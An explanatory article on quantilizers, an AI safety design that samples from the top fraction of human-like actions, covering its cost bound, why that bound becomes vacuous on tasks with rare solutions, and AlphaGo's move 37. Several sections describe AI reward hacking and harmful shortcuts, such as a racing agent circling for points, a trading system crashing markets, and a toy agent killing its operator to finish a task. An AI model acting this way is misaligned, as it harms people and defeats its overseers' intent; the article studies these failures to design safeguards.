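# Why quantilizers lose their safety bound on tasks whose solutions are rare under human behavior

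## What a quantilizer is and what its safety bound says

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an AI system that chooses actions by a numerical score without maximizing that score. It starts from the actions that a trusted source, usually a human, might take in the same situation, keeps the best-scoring fraction of them, and picks one at random. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the safety of advanced AI, introduced the design in 2015. Taylor's paper *Quantilizers* followed in 2016 at the *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

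If a quantilizer keeps the top fraction q, its expected harm is provably at most 1/q times the expected harm of copying the trusted source. If it keeps the top tenth, for example, its expected harm is at most ten times as high. This bound becomes weak on tasks that people almost never solve, because a quantilizer can find those rare solutions reliably only if q is tiny, which makes 1/q enormous. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer more as a tool for thinking about such problems than as something an engineer could build today.

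### Why maximizing a flawed score goes wrong

An expected utility maximizer, the usual model of an ideal agent, assigns every outcome a score and takes the action with the highest average score. This goes badly when the score omits something people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of Taylor's work, describes a system whose only task is to make money on the stock market. Its score doesn't penalize a market crash, so if the most profitable strategy would cause one, the system follows that strategy. Real systems have failed in similar but smaller ways. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a program trained on the boat-racing game Coastrunners that drove in a small circle to hit a single boost instead of finishing the race, because circling earned more points.

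The failure is systematic because an action can score highest either by being good or by being overrated, so searching for the highest score also favors large overestimates. Checking the score against ordinary behavior will not expose rare overrated actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the method that trains chatbots on people's preferences, explains that a learned reward can be accurate on average over the comparisons people made, and optimization can still concentrate on responses whose reward is much too high.

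*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a small numerical example. A generator produces three outputs with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, because the reward mixes true acceptability with an irrelevant feature that is strong in the third output. The reward ranks the two common outputs correctly and correlates positively with acceptability across everything the generator produces. But a maximizer always chooses the third output, which is the least acceptable.

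*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of "reward hacking" on this pattern. A score is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations that some base policy, an ordinary way of behaving, leads to. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces less true reward than the base policy did. In one example, a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers in a traffic simulator. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as every car drives roughly as a person would, but the correlation breaks down once a learning algorithm optimizes speed directly.

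Telling the system to stop at "good enough", which economists call satisficing, doesn't rule out extreme plans. LessWrong's *Mild optimization* gives the example of a system that must paint one car pink and may adopt any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success. A modest plan passes, but so does a wildly extreme plan with a 0.99999999 chance, and so does building a second machine that maximizes. The threshold excludes only plans that score too low. Excluding plans that score suspiciously high requires information from outside the score, and Taylor's design uses a record or model of how people behave.

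### The definition

The setup consists of a set of possible actions and three functions on it. The *base distribution* D gives the probability D(a) that the trusted source would take action a. The *proxy utility* U(a) is the score the system uses to rank actions. The *hidden cost* c(a) is the harm done by the action that U does not count. It is never negative, and neither the system nor its designer needs to know it. The true value of an action is U(a) − c(a).

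A *q-quantilizer*, for some q between 0 and 1, ranks the actions by U, best first, and goes down the list adding up their base probabilities until the total reaches q. It discards the remaining actions and draws one of those it kept, in proportion to D. The kept actions have a combined base probability of q, so each is drawn with probability D(a)/q. If the last action kept would push the total above q, only the part of its base probability needed to reach q counts.

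The "top tenth" here is a tenth of the base distribution's probability, not a tenth of the actions. Even if a million bizarre plans outscore everything a person would normally try, together they take up almost none of the top tenth if a person would choose any of them only once in a billion occasions. In MIRI's example, a system has the task of curing cancer. A badly specified score might favor lowering cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal illness, but a person would hardly ever do this, so the quantilizer is correspondingly unlikely to. It is also unlikely to hand the job to a maximizer, provided the base distribution makes that choice rare.

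At q = 1 the quantilizer keeps everything and just imitates the trusted source. As q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer that never takes an action with zero probability under D. Intermediate values of q can do better than either extreme. In the three-output case above, average acceptability is 0.743 under imitation and 0.4 under maximization. A quantilizer with q = 0.51 keeps the overrated third output and the good first output, draws the good one about 96 percent of the time, and averages 0.88.

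### The cost bound

The theorem rests on one inequality. Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer gives to action a. Then for every action

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

The quantilizer gives each action above the line probability D(a)/q and each action below it zero. The action on the line gets the remaining probability, which is at most D(a)/q because adding that action's full base probability would bring the running total to q or more.

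Now multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

expected cost under Q = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under D.

In this cost bound, the factor 1/q is the quantilizer's *multiplier*, the largest factor by which it can increase any action's base probability. Taylor had reached the core of the argument earlier in 2015, in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, a post about a machine that studies human-made burritos and then prints new ones atom by atom. The post measures how far the machine's output strays from the natural distribution in "bits of unnaturalness", which are equivalent to the base-2 logarithm of the multiplier. A tenfold multiplier is about 3.3 bits. If the two distributions differ by only a few bits, the expected cost of printing a burrito cannot be much higher than that of drawing one from the natural distribution.

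The bound is attractive because it assumes little. The proof holds whatever c measures, so the designer does not have to foresee or list the ways an action might do harm, as long as the trusted source seldom does them. The guarantee is relative, though, so whether a tenfold increase in harm is acceptable depends on how much harm the base already does. It also covers only a single decision, because the multipliers can compound over a series of separate decisions.

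The bound requires costs to be nonnegative. Multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it, so the proof fails for an action with a hidden benefit, and a quantilizer can actually lose that benefit. Suppose people take an action nine times in ten, and it has an unscored benefit of 1,000, but the quantilizer discards it because its score is mediocre. The imitator gets an expected benefit of 900 and the quantilizer gets none, even though the bound on costs still holds. A commenter on the burrito post noted early on that capping losses doesn't limit how much worse than its base a quantilizer can do in overall utility. The post raises the concern that even making a burrito might change history for better or worse through butterfly effects. Half of all burritos might turn out well, and a quantilizer with q = 0.5, or one bit of unnaturalness, could discard that half.

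### Why no other policy can do better on the same terms

A different policy might offer the same protection and earn a higher score. Taylor showed that none does. Take any policy P, meaning any assignment of probabilities to actions, and suppose that its expected cost is at most 1/q times the base's for *every* non-negative cost function. Among those functions is one that gives a single action a\* a cost of 1 and every other action a cost of 0. Under it, expected cost is just the probability of taking a\*, so the guarantee becomes

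P(a\*) ≤ D(a\*)/q.

Since a\* could be any action, P must respect this cap for every action. The proof of the cost bound already showed the converse, that a policy under the cap satisfies the bound, so the two conditions are equivalent.

The remaining problem is to distribute a total probability of one over the actions so that the expected score is as high as possible and no action a exceeds its cap of D(a)/q. The solution is to fill the highest-scoring action to its cap, then the next highest, and so on until the total reaches one. Any other distribution puts probability on some action while a higher-scoring one is still below its cap, so moving probability to the higher-scoring action would raise the expected score. A q-quantilizer produces exactly this optimal distribution.

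The argument also shows that this kind of protection requires randomizing. A policy that always takes the same action a has a multiplier of 1/D(a), which is huge for an unusual action and infinite for one that people never take. Carey points out that this problem affects many methods that combine imitation with optimization. An algorithm that scores actions on both reward and resemblance to human behavior, then takes the one with the highest total, still puts all its probability on one action. Where actions vary continuously, as with the angle of a joint, every individual action has zero base probability, so such an algorithm has no guarantee.

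The optimality result matters to a designer who wants protection against every possible cost function. A designer who knew that a certain rare action was harmless could safely let the system take it more often than the cap allows, but the quantilizer is the best policy for a designer without such knowledge.

### Three actions

Suppose a trading system can take one of three actions. A is a routine trade that the human trader makes 90 percent of the time. B is a cleverer trade that the human makes 9 percent of the time. C is a manipulation that the human carries out 1 percent of the time, and it earns the most but damages the market. The proxy utilities of A, B and C are 1, 5 and 10, and their hidden costs are 0, 0 and 100.

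At q = 0.1, the system goes down the ranking from C, which has base probability 0.01, to B, whose 0.09 brings the total to exactly 0.10. It discards A and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.1, which gives C a probability of 0.1 and B a probability of 0.9. Expected proxy utility is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and expected hidden cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. The table adds three other values of q, including q = 0.5, where the cutoff falls within A's probability and the system keeps only part of it.

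| q | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Expected proxy utility | Expected hidden cost | Cost bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.45 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 1.90 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 5.50 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

The hidden cost equals the bound in every row, so no tighter bound could hold in general. The two are equal because all the harm comes from C, the action with the highest score. If the same average harm were spread evenly, with a cost of 1 on each action, expected cost would stay at 1 for every q. If it all came from A, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do no harm. A quantilizer's expected cost may therefore be far below the bound. But it is plausible for the harm to be concentrated in the highest-scoring action. C scores well because the score ignores what C does to the market, and quantilizers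 are meant to guard against shortcuts that look good because of what they leave out.

### A guaranteed value when the score is right only on average

Taylor later arrived at the same design from another direction, which does more to explain how one might choose q. Let V(a) be the true value of an action. The designer does not know V, but does know that the score is off by no more than some amount k on average when the base distribution supplies the actions:

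Σ D(a) |U(a) − V(a)| ≤ k.

People can estimate k by sampling ordinary human actions and comparing the score with careful judgments of how those actions turned out. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected V in the worst case that k allows.

The worst case is an opponent who sees the policy and then chooses V to make it look as bad as possible. The opponent has no reason to set V above U anywhere, so the gap U − V is a hidden cost as defined above, with an average of at most k under the base distribution. The opponent does the most damage by putting all of that cost on the action a\* whose probability the policy has raised by the largest factor. If that factor is m, the opponent gives a\* a cost of k/D(a\*). The average cost is then exactly k under the base distribution and P(a\*) × k/D(a\*) = mk under the policy. The policy's guaranteed value is therefore its expected score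 minus mk.

For any given multiplier m, the policy with the highest expected score is the quantilizer with q = 1/m. So the best guarantee belongs to some quantilizer, and its size is

expected U under Q − k/q.

Carey gives a full proof of this formula under the slightly different assumption that human demonstrations cause an average loss of at most k through whatever the score omits. LessWrong's page on mild optimization explains intuitively that an agent aiming at one outcome gives the opponent a single target, while a quantilizer spreads its choice over a range of good outcomes.

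The best choice among the three values of q depends on k. Moving from q = 1 to q = 0.1 raises the multiplier from 1 to 10 and the expected score from 1.45 to 5.5, a gain of 0.45 per unit of multiplier. Moving from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 adds 90 units but only 4.5 points of score, or 0.05 per unit. Each added unit also lowers the guaranteed value by k. The best guarantee therefore comes from imitation (q = 1) if k is above 0.45, from q = 0.1 if k is between 0.05 and 0.45, and from q = 0.01, which means choosing C, if k is below 0.05. With k = 0.1, the guaranteed values at q = 1, 0.1 and 0.01 are 1.35, 4.5 and 0. With k = 1, the average harm in the table, they are 0.45, −4.5 and −90. If k exceeds 1.45, even imitation has a negative guarantee, so a system that can get a value of zero by doing nothing should do nothing.

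Other assumptions about the score's accuracy lead to other penalties. Taylor assumes that the score's average error is small, while Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the score correlates with true reward and derive a guarantee that depends on the chi-squared divergence. This divergence averages the squared ratio between the policy's probabilities and the base's, whereas a quantilizer's guarantee depends on the largest ratio. They apply it to the situations a policy leads to as well as to its actions. In four realistic settings, including language-model training, this penalty prevented reward hacking better than the one now in common use. Both approaches penalize departures from ordinary behavior, and the penalty is smaller when the score is more accurate.

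Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) concludes that for many scores the best quantilizer is the imitator. A smaller q is better when there is a "sweet spot" of actions that are fairly common and also much better than average. The actions need to be fairly common because a rare top action adds to the guarantee, per unit of multiplier, only its base probability times its lead in score over the next best action. For C that is 0.01 × 5, the 0.05 found above. With k = 1, C would have to outscore B by 100 points before singling it out improved the guarantee. If the human trader chose C once in a million trades, the required lead would be a million points.

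## A task that one human attempt in a million solves

Suppose a chemist is designing a drug, and one in a million of the molecules they propose works. The *success mass* p is the probability that one draw from the base distribution solves the task, so here p is 0.000001. A system that copies the chemist is as safe as the chemist but will almost never find a drug. A useful system has to succeed far more often than the chemist, and the size of that improvement limits how strong its safety bound can be.

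### The smallest possible multiplier

Take any policy P that solves the task with probability s, and let m be its multiplier, so that P(a) ≤ m × D(a) for every action a. Adding up this inequality over only the actions that solve the task gives

s ≤ m × p, and therefore m ≥ s/p.

The proof uses no special property of quantilizers, so the result holds for every policy, including a maximizer and a second chemist who happens to know the answer. Any policy that is certain to solve the one-in-a-million task makes some action at least a million times likelier than under the base distribution. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the factor is at least 500,000, and for one that succeeds once in a hundred tries, it is at least 10,000.

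A quantilizer can achieve this minimum. If the score ranks every working molecule above every failure, a quantilizer with q = p/s keeps all the working molecules, and they make up a share s of what it keeps. Other policies may have a far larger multiplier. Suppose a thousand molecules would work, and the chemist proposes each of them once in a billion attempts. A policy that always proposes the same working molecule has a multiplier of a billion, while a quantilizer with q = p picks among all thousand at random and has a multiplier of a million.

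This assumes that the score separates solutions from failures. Suppose that for every working molecule in the base distribution there are nine duds that score just as well. A quantilizer that keeps all ten in a million then succeeds one time in ten, and lowering q will not help unless the score distinguishes the duds from the working molecules. The rarer the solutions, the rarer such duds have to be, because even a tiny rate of false positives can exceed the rate of successes.

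### How rare the harm has to be

A large multiplier matters only if the base distribution has some chance of causing harm. If a catastrophe has a hidden cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the probability of catastrophe. The *harm mass* h is the probability that one draw from the base distribution causes a catastrophe. By the cost bound, a policy with multiplier m causes a catastrophe with probability at most mh. A policy that succeeds with probability s has a multiplier of at least s/p, so the best bound it can have is sh/p, or h/p if it always succeeds.

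If one in a billion of the chemist's attempts would cause a catastrophe, perhaps by creating something far more dangerous than the disease, the bound on a reliable quantilizer's chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent. If one in a million would, the bound is 100 percent. A bound at or above the worst possible cost is called a *vacuous bound* because it rules nothing out.

The guarantee depends on how rare the harm is relative to the solution, so a rare solution does not ruin it by itself. If people solve a task once in a hundred attempts and cause a catastrophe once in 100,000, the bound on the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent. The bound is the same for a task that people solve once in a million attempts, with a catastrophe once in a billion.

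Accepting a lower success rate does not improve the trade-off. At s = 0.01 the bound falls from 0.1 percent to 0.001 percent, but getting a working drug now takes a hundred runs on average, and if the risks of the separate runs add up, the total is back at 0.1 percent. The extreme case is to copy the chemist and carry out every proposal until one works. That takes a million attempts on average, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, for a total of 0.001 expected catastrophes. The bound on a reliable quantilizer therefore equals the risk of letting people keep trying until they succeed, so it is acceptable only if a million human attempts at the task would be, and in that case there is no reason to object to it.

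Whether 0.1 percent is good enough also depends on the stakes. The guaranteed value of a quantilizer is its expected score minus k/q, where k is the average hidden cost under the base distribution. Suppose that a solution scores W and a failure scores nothing. With q = p/s the guarantee becomes

sW − sk/p = (s/p) × (pW − k).

The second bracket is the guarantee for plain imitation, meaning a single human attempt. On an all-or-nothing task, quantilizing multiplies this guarantee by s/p, which can never change its sign. If a catastrophe costs C, then k = hC, and the guarantee is positive only when h/p is less than W/C. At h/p = 0.001, the guarantee is well above zero if the catastrophe is a hundred times as bad as a cure is good, and exactly zero if it is a thousand times as bad. For anything worse, such as human extinction, the guarantee is negative, which favors leaving the task alone.

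### A vacuous bound and the actual risk

With q = p, the quantilizer draws from the base distribution restricted to solutions, so its chance of causing a catastrophe is the share of human solutions that are also catastrophic. The theorem does not take this share into account, so its bound of 100 percent allows for the worst case, in which every solution is catastrophic, and does not show that the system is dangerous.

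With h at one in a billion, a trillion attempts by the chemist would contain about a million working drugs and a thousand catastrophes. If harm and success are independent, a working drug is as likely to be catastrophic as any other proposal, and the quantilizer's risk stays at one in a billion despite its multiplier of a million. If every catastrophe comes from a working molecule, a thousand of the million solutions are catastrophic and the risk is 0.1 percent. If no working molecule is catastrophic, the risk is zero and the quantilizer is safer than the chemist. The table gives the same three cases for larger harm masses, with p fixed at one in a million.

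| Harm mass h | Risk if harm is independent of success | Risk if harm and success overlap as much as possible | Risk if they never overlap | Cost bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 100% | 0 | 100% (vacuous) |
| 1 in a thousand | 0.1% | 100% | 0 | above 100% (vacuous) |

The last row has a thousand times as many catastrophes as solutions. Some of those catastrophes must therefore fail to solve the task, but every solution could still be catastrophic.

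### Whether rare solutions tend to be harmful

One reason to doubt independence is that actions that give the system more power, such as removing the people who might interfere, can make a difficult goal easier to reach. Such actions will then be more common among successful attempts than among attempts in general.

In *The murderous shortcut*, Kwa (2024) built a small model of this effect. An agent has to place N bricks in a row to build a Lego tower while a human operator is present. At each step it randomly places a normal brick (probability 1/4), places a wobbly brick (probability 1/4), or does nothing (probability just under 1/2). With probability 10⁻²⁰, it instead presses a button that kills the operator and also places a brick. Kwa then looks only at the runs that complete the tower, the runs that a quantilizer with q = p would sample from.

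In the first version of the game, both kinds of brick are acceptable. Killing the operator is one more way to place a brick, and it remains unlikely until the tower has around 10²⁰ bricks. In the second version, the operator is clumsy and knocks over the tower if it contains a wobbly brick. If the operator survives, a successful run must use only normal bricks, while a run that begins with the operator's murder can use either kind. Each further brick roughly doubles the odds that a successful run includes a murder. By Kwa's formula, the probability passes one half at 65 bricks and is above 99 percent at 75.

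The cost bound is vacuous in both versions because the agent's base behavior leads to harm much more often than success. Over 75 steps, that behavior includes a murder with probability about 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁹. It completes the tower with probability about 3 × 10⁻²³ in the first version and about 10⁻⁴² in the second. Yet the actual chance of harm is around one in 10¹⁸ in the first version, but harm is nearly certain in the second. Kwa gets similar results from several variants, including a maze where a shortcut that involves murder halves the route, but describes the assumptions as unrealistic and the model as more interesting than directly worrying.

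Rob Bensinger of MIRI makes a much stronger claim about real tasks in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He considers a random plan drawn from all the plans anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely. He argues that if all we know about the plan is that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as running a working copy of a human brain on a computer, then carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. In the terms used here, nearly all the success mass of such a task would also be harm mass.

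Alex Turner, who wrote a doctoral thesis on why AI systems might seek power, objects that such arguments treat danger as a fact about plans alone. Turner's *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* points out that "most successful plans" has no meaning until someone chooses a probability distribution over plans, and the distribution an AI actually generates plans from may be very different. A system averse to lying will settle on different plans from one that hates people, even if both succeed. A commenter replied that counting plans can still be informative, giving the example of two equal containers of gas joined by an open sliding door. Nearly every arrangement of the particles is close to an even split, which explains why nobody will shut the door with more than 55 percent of the gas on one side, even though a fast enough mechanism could in principle do it.

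For quantilizers, Turner's point is the more important one, because the designer chooses the distribution. A random short plan that produces a brain emulation may well be lethal, but that is weak evidence about the plans human researchers would write. Turner's point is less comforting when p is tiny, because the one proposal in a million that works comes from the far tail of human behavior, and we can't assume it resembles what people usually do.

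### What it takes to know the harm mass

A designer can use the ratio h/p only if they know h. If the true harm mass is h, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent attempts is (1 − h)ⁿ. This drops below 5 percent once n passes about 3/h, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After n harmless attempts, the designer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that h is at most 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

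Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, point out that software testers may need many thousands of runs to see a failure that affects one input in ten thousand. A harm mass of one in a billion is 100,000 times smaller than that failure rate. By the rule of three, the chemist would need about three billion harmless attempts to support the 0.1 percent bound, which would take more than 8,000 years at a thousand attempts a day.

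Engineers of safety-critical software face the same testing problem. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method can feasibly measure the reliability such systems need. Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, stresses that this limit came from expert deliberation and public commitment, and that society would have to choose a limit for AI in the same way. If society allowed the drug-design system a one-in-a-billion risk per use, the bound would require a harm mass a million times smaller, one in 10¹⁵, and confirming it would take three quadrillion harmless attempts.

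Current safety tests for AI models are nowhere near this scale. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, looks at AdvBench, a standard set of 520 prompts meant to draw harmful answers from a language model. Even a perfect result shows only that the harm rate is below about 1 in 174. Kaur also considers a test with 100,000 independent trials. For any harm rate below roughly 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result would shift the odds between that rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two. For harms this rare, Kaur advises looking for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

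Ray and Thakkar's tool analyzes a program's code as well as running it, and it needs up to a hundred times fewer runs on programs whose rare failures are confined to particular regions of the input. A human chemist has no source code to analyze, so with a human base distribution the designer would have to use methods that estimate rare harms from smaller samples, and those methods require their own assumptions.

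At one success in a million, three billion attempts would also produce about 3,000 working drugs, so a team able to collect the evidence would no longer need the quantilizer to find one. Those 3,000 drugs would be enough evidence without the failed attempts. A quantilizer with q = p draws only from solutions, so if none of 3,000 independent solutions is catastrophic, its risk is at most 0.1 percent by the rule of three, whatever happened in the failed attempts. However rare solutions are, confirming that the risk is at most t takes about 3/t harmless ones, but a task counts as hard only because people have very few solutions to it.

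The team could instead try to pool evidence from other work. Chemists have proposed a great many molecules for other diseases, and if the harm mass is the same for every disease, all of those proposals count as evidence. But this works only if the proposals are a fair sample of what people would do on the new task, and Kaur lists that match between test and use as a separate condition that no number of trials can replace. A long record of harmless work on ordinary problems may be weak evidence about attempts at a much more ambitious one.

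Errors in modeling the chemist are a further problem when q is small. Carey notes that practical quantilizers have only samples of human behavior and must approximate the distribution behind them. Suppose that a learned model of the chemist puts one millionth of its probability on actions the chemist would never take. At q = 0.1 this hardly matters, because those actions can make up at most one part in 100,000 of the kept fraction, but at q = 0.000001 they can fill it completely if the score favors them.

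### Twenty bits of output

A q-quantilizer performs about as well on any goal as a perfect maximizer whose output is limited to log₂(1/q) bits. This equivalence holds only up to a fixed number of extra bits. For the one-in-a-million task, the limit is about 20 bits, or roughly two and a half characters of ordinary text.

The first half shows that the limited maximizer can do what the quantilizer does. A fixed pseudorandom procedure generates a long numbered list of samples from the base distribution. About one entry in a million belongs to the top millionth, so a list of three million entries has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one. The maximizer finds the best entry and outputs its number, which takes between 21 and 22 bits. A simple machine can then look up the entry and carry it out.

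The second half shows that the quantilizer can do what the limited maximizer does, assuming that any strategy that takes n bits to write down has a probability of at least about 2⁻ⁿ in the base distribution. A uniformly random string of bits has this property if the machine that reads it stops at the end of the first complete instruction. The best strategy with a 20-bit description then has a base probability of about one in a million, and a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q will keep only strategies that score at least as well.

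Some critics on AI safety forums take this equivalence as a reason to give up on quantilizers. Researchers had already considered controlling a powerful AI by restricting its outputs, and had mostly found the idea unsatisfying. If a quantilizer amounts to the same thing, it has the same weakness.

The reply is that what 20 bits of selection can do depends on the base distribution. If a robot has to make coffee and the base distribution consists of random signals to its motors, almost no draw succeeds, so q has to be extremely small. If people instead steer the robot with a joystick and succeed about half the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 can already do better than they do. It corresponds to a superintelligence that may send only two bits, which select among human performances. The equivalence also covers only how well the two systems score, not how much harm they do. Twenty bits that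 pick one of a million proposals by a careful chemist are less alarming than 20 bits that pick one of a million arbitrary programs, but they are still enough to single out the most dangerous proposal if it has the best score.

### Whether the tasks that matter are this rare

How much this matters depends on what people would want a quantilizer for. When MIRI announced the design, it used curing cancer as an example and presented the quantilizer as potentially more useful than a digital copy of a person. Others have doubted that it suits such a task. In *Why don’t quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* (2023), Alex Altair asked why the system should not choose between the 90th and 99th percentiles, to avoid the most extreme actions. One reply was that this would be fine for stacking blocks. Curing cancer, or supervising the training of a superhuman AI, requires actions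 that people are very unlikely to take, and a system restricted to likely actions cannot take them. If one attempt in a million succeeds and the score ranks it at the top, Altair's cutoff removes every solution along with the rest of the top 1 percent.

LessWrong's page on mild optimization extends the worry from single tasks to the future as a whole. If good long-run outcomes are very improbable, a quantilizer will tend to fall short of them, because it avoids narrowing down the future too much, even toward very good outcomes. This assumes that the base distribution reflects the present course of events and that this course is unlikely to lead to a good future. If people were already likely to reach a good future without help, the objection would be much weaker, but there would also be much less reason to build the system.

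Taylor recognized this problem in 2015, when she left open whether an organization with a superintelligent but conservative agent could use it to reduce existential risk drastically, for instance by shutting down rogue AI projects. The answer depends on which capabilities the job requires and whether a conservative agent can supply them. If the job requires a plan that human strategists would produce once in a million tries, the s/p result applies to any agent that reliably finds such a plan, and only evidence about the overlap between successful plans and harmful ones could show that the agent is safe.

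Carey is more hopeful about some tasks, arguing that a quantilizer can be suitable where it is enough to do somewhat better than the human demonstrator, so that q need not be very small. Carey also requires that some high-scoring actions be fairly common, that people convey everything important through either the score or their own behavior, and that the system not make enormous unseen benefits less frequent.

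Tasks with degrees of success are the most likely to qualify. Suppose that the quality of human attempts follows a bell curve. The average attempt is then about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean in the top tenth, 2.7 in the top hundredth, and 5 in the top millionth. Going from the top hundredth to the top millionth makes the multiplier 10,000 times larger but less than doubles the improvement. A designer who wants better code reviews or legal drafts can therefore get over half of the possible gain with a multiplier of 100, while one who needs a cure that works gets almost nothing until q is close to p. In 2019, Carey considered it an open question whether any task with a large effect on the world's future belongs to the first group, and looked to experiments for an answer.

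## AlphaGo's move 37, which one human player in ten thousand would have chosen

The chemist's odds are invented, but in the board game Go, a machine made an excellent move and its developers reported how likely a person was to make the same one. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a professional with 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, it put a black stone on the fifth line, in the middle of empty space. Announcers and many of the Go players in the room thought the move was a mistake, according to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025). AlphaGo won the game.

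### Where the figure comes from

Just after the match, Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, "based on our data". Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October, says on Google Arts & Culture that the number came from AlphaGo's calculations. Neither says which part of the program produced it, but it probably came from the policy network described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). Given a board position, this network returns a probability for every legal move. It was trained to predict strong human players' next moves. The data came from KGS, an online Go server, and comprised 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan. On positions held back for testing, the network's first guess matched the human's move 57 percent of the time.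 *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that the version that beat Lee had a larger policy network with more training, but was otherwise similar in most respects.

The 1-in-10,000 figure is a model's estimate, and nobody could have checked it by counting games. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that 99 percent of professional games have departed from every earlier recorded game by move 21, so by move 37 there is almost never a past game to look up. A network can be right about common moves and still be several times too high or too low about a very rare one, so the figure is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

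Lee won the fourth game after playing move 78, which Google's account also describes as a 1 in 10,000 choice. People play such improbable moves fairly often. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, and if 200 of them each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, a player will choose one of those 200 on one turn in 50. Most of these improbable moves are bad, and excellent ones are much rarer.

### How the search overrode the human prior

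The policy network on its own would almost never have played move 37. AlphaGo used the network's probabilities only as the starting point for a search through possible continuations. For each move it kept three numbers: the prior probability P from the policy network, the number of visits N the search had made to the move, and the average value Q of the positions reached through it, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Each simulated line of play followed the move with the highest total of

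Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N),

where "total visits" counts visits to all the moves available in that position and c is a constant, set to 5 for the match against Fan Hui. At the end of each line AlphaGo judged the position in two ways and averaged the results. A second network, the value network, predicted the winner, and a fast, cruder policy played the game out to the end. The average then updated Q for every move along the line. When time ran out, AlphaGo played the move with the most visits.

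The second term is a bonus that favors moves people would consider, and it shrinks as visits accumulate. Suppose the search has run 10,000 simulations and nearly all went to a conventional move with a prior of 0.5. The bonus for that move has fallen to 5 × 0.5 × 100 / 10,001, or about 0.025. An untried move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 has a bonus of 5 × 0.0001 × 100 = 0.05. If the values of the two moves are about equal, the search now tries the rare one. A single visit halves its bonus, and the move then gets many more visits only if the lines that follow it turn out well. The human prior therefore controls how soon the search tries a move, but with enough simulations the value estimates determine which move AlphaGo plays.

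The prior was there to save computation, since a search that gave all 250 moves equal attention would waste most of its effort. Silver, Huang and colleagues also had a second policy network, improved through games against earlier versions of itself, that beat the human-trained one in more than 80 percent of games. But AlphaGo played better with the human-trained network as its prior. Their explanation is that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the stronger network concentrates on the single best one.

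### What a quantilizer over human moves would need

Suppose a quantilizer uses the probabilities from AlphaGo's policy network as its base distribution and AlphaGo's evaluation as its score, and the evaluation ranks move 37 first. With q = 0.0001, the quantilizer always plays the move. With q = 0.001 it plays it one time in ten, and with q = 0.1 one time in a thousand. Any policy that plays the move reliably must make it about 10,000 times as likely as it is under human play. AlphaGo does this too, because it doesn't choose at random among good moves. The quantilizer's cost bound for this one turn is then 10,000 times the average human cost. If people did something catastrophic on one turn in 10,000, that bound would guarantee nothing.

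All this depends on where the score ranks move 37. If the score ranked just one other move above it, and people played that move 1 percent of the time, no value of q would give move 37 more than about a 1 percent chance. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 might still play strong Go, since it would choose every move from the best tenth of human play, and there may have been other ways to win the second game. But it would very rarely play the unusual moves, such as move 37, that made AlphaGo famous.

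### Why the lost bound did no harm

In Go, the score captures almost everything that matters. AlphaGo's reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 before the end. The rules define winning completely, and an odd stone on the fifth line has no side effects comparable to a market crash. Because there is practically no hidden harm, the penalty in a quantilizer's guaranteed value stays negligible even at a multiplier of 10,000, and the best policy is to play the highest-scoring move every time. This follows from the nature of Go, so DeepMind didn't need billions of harmless human games to establish it.

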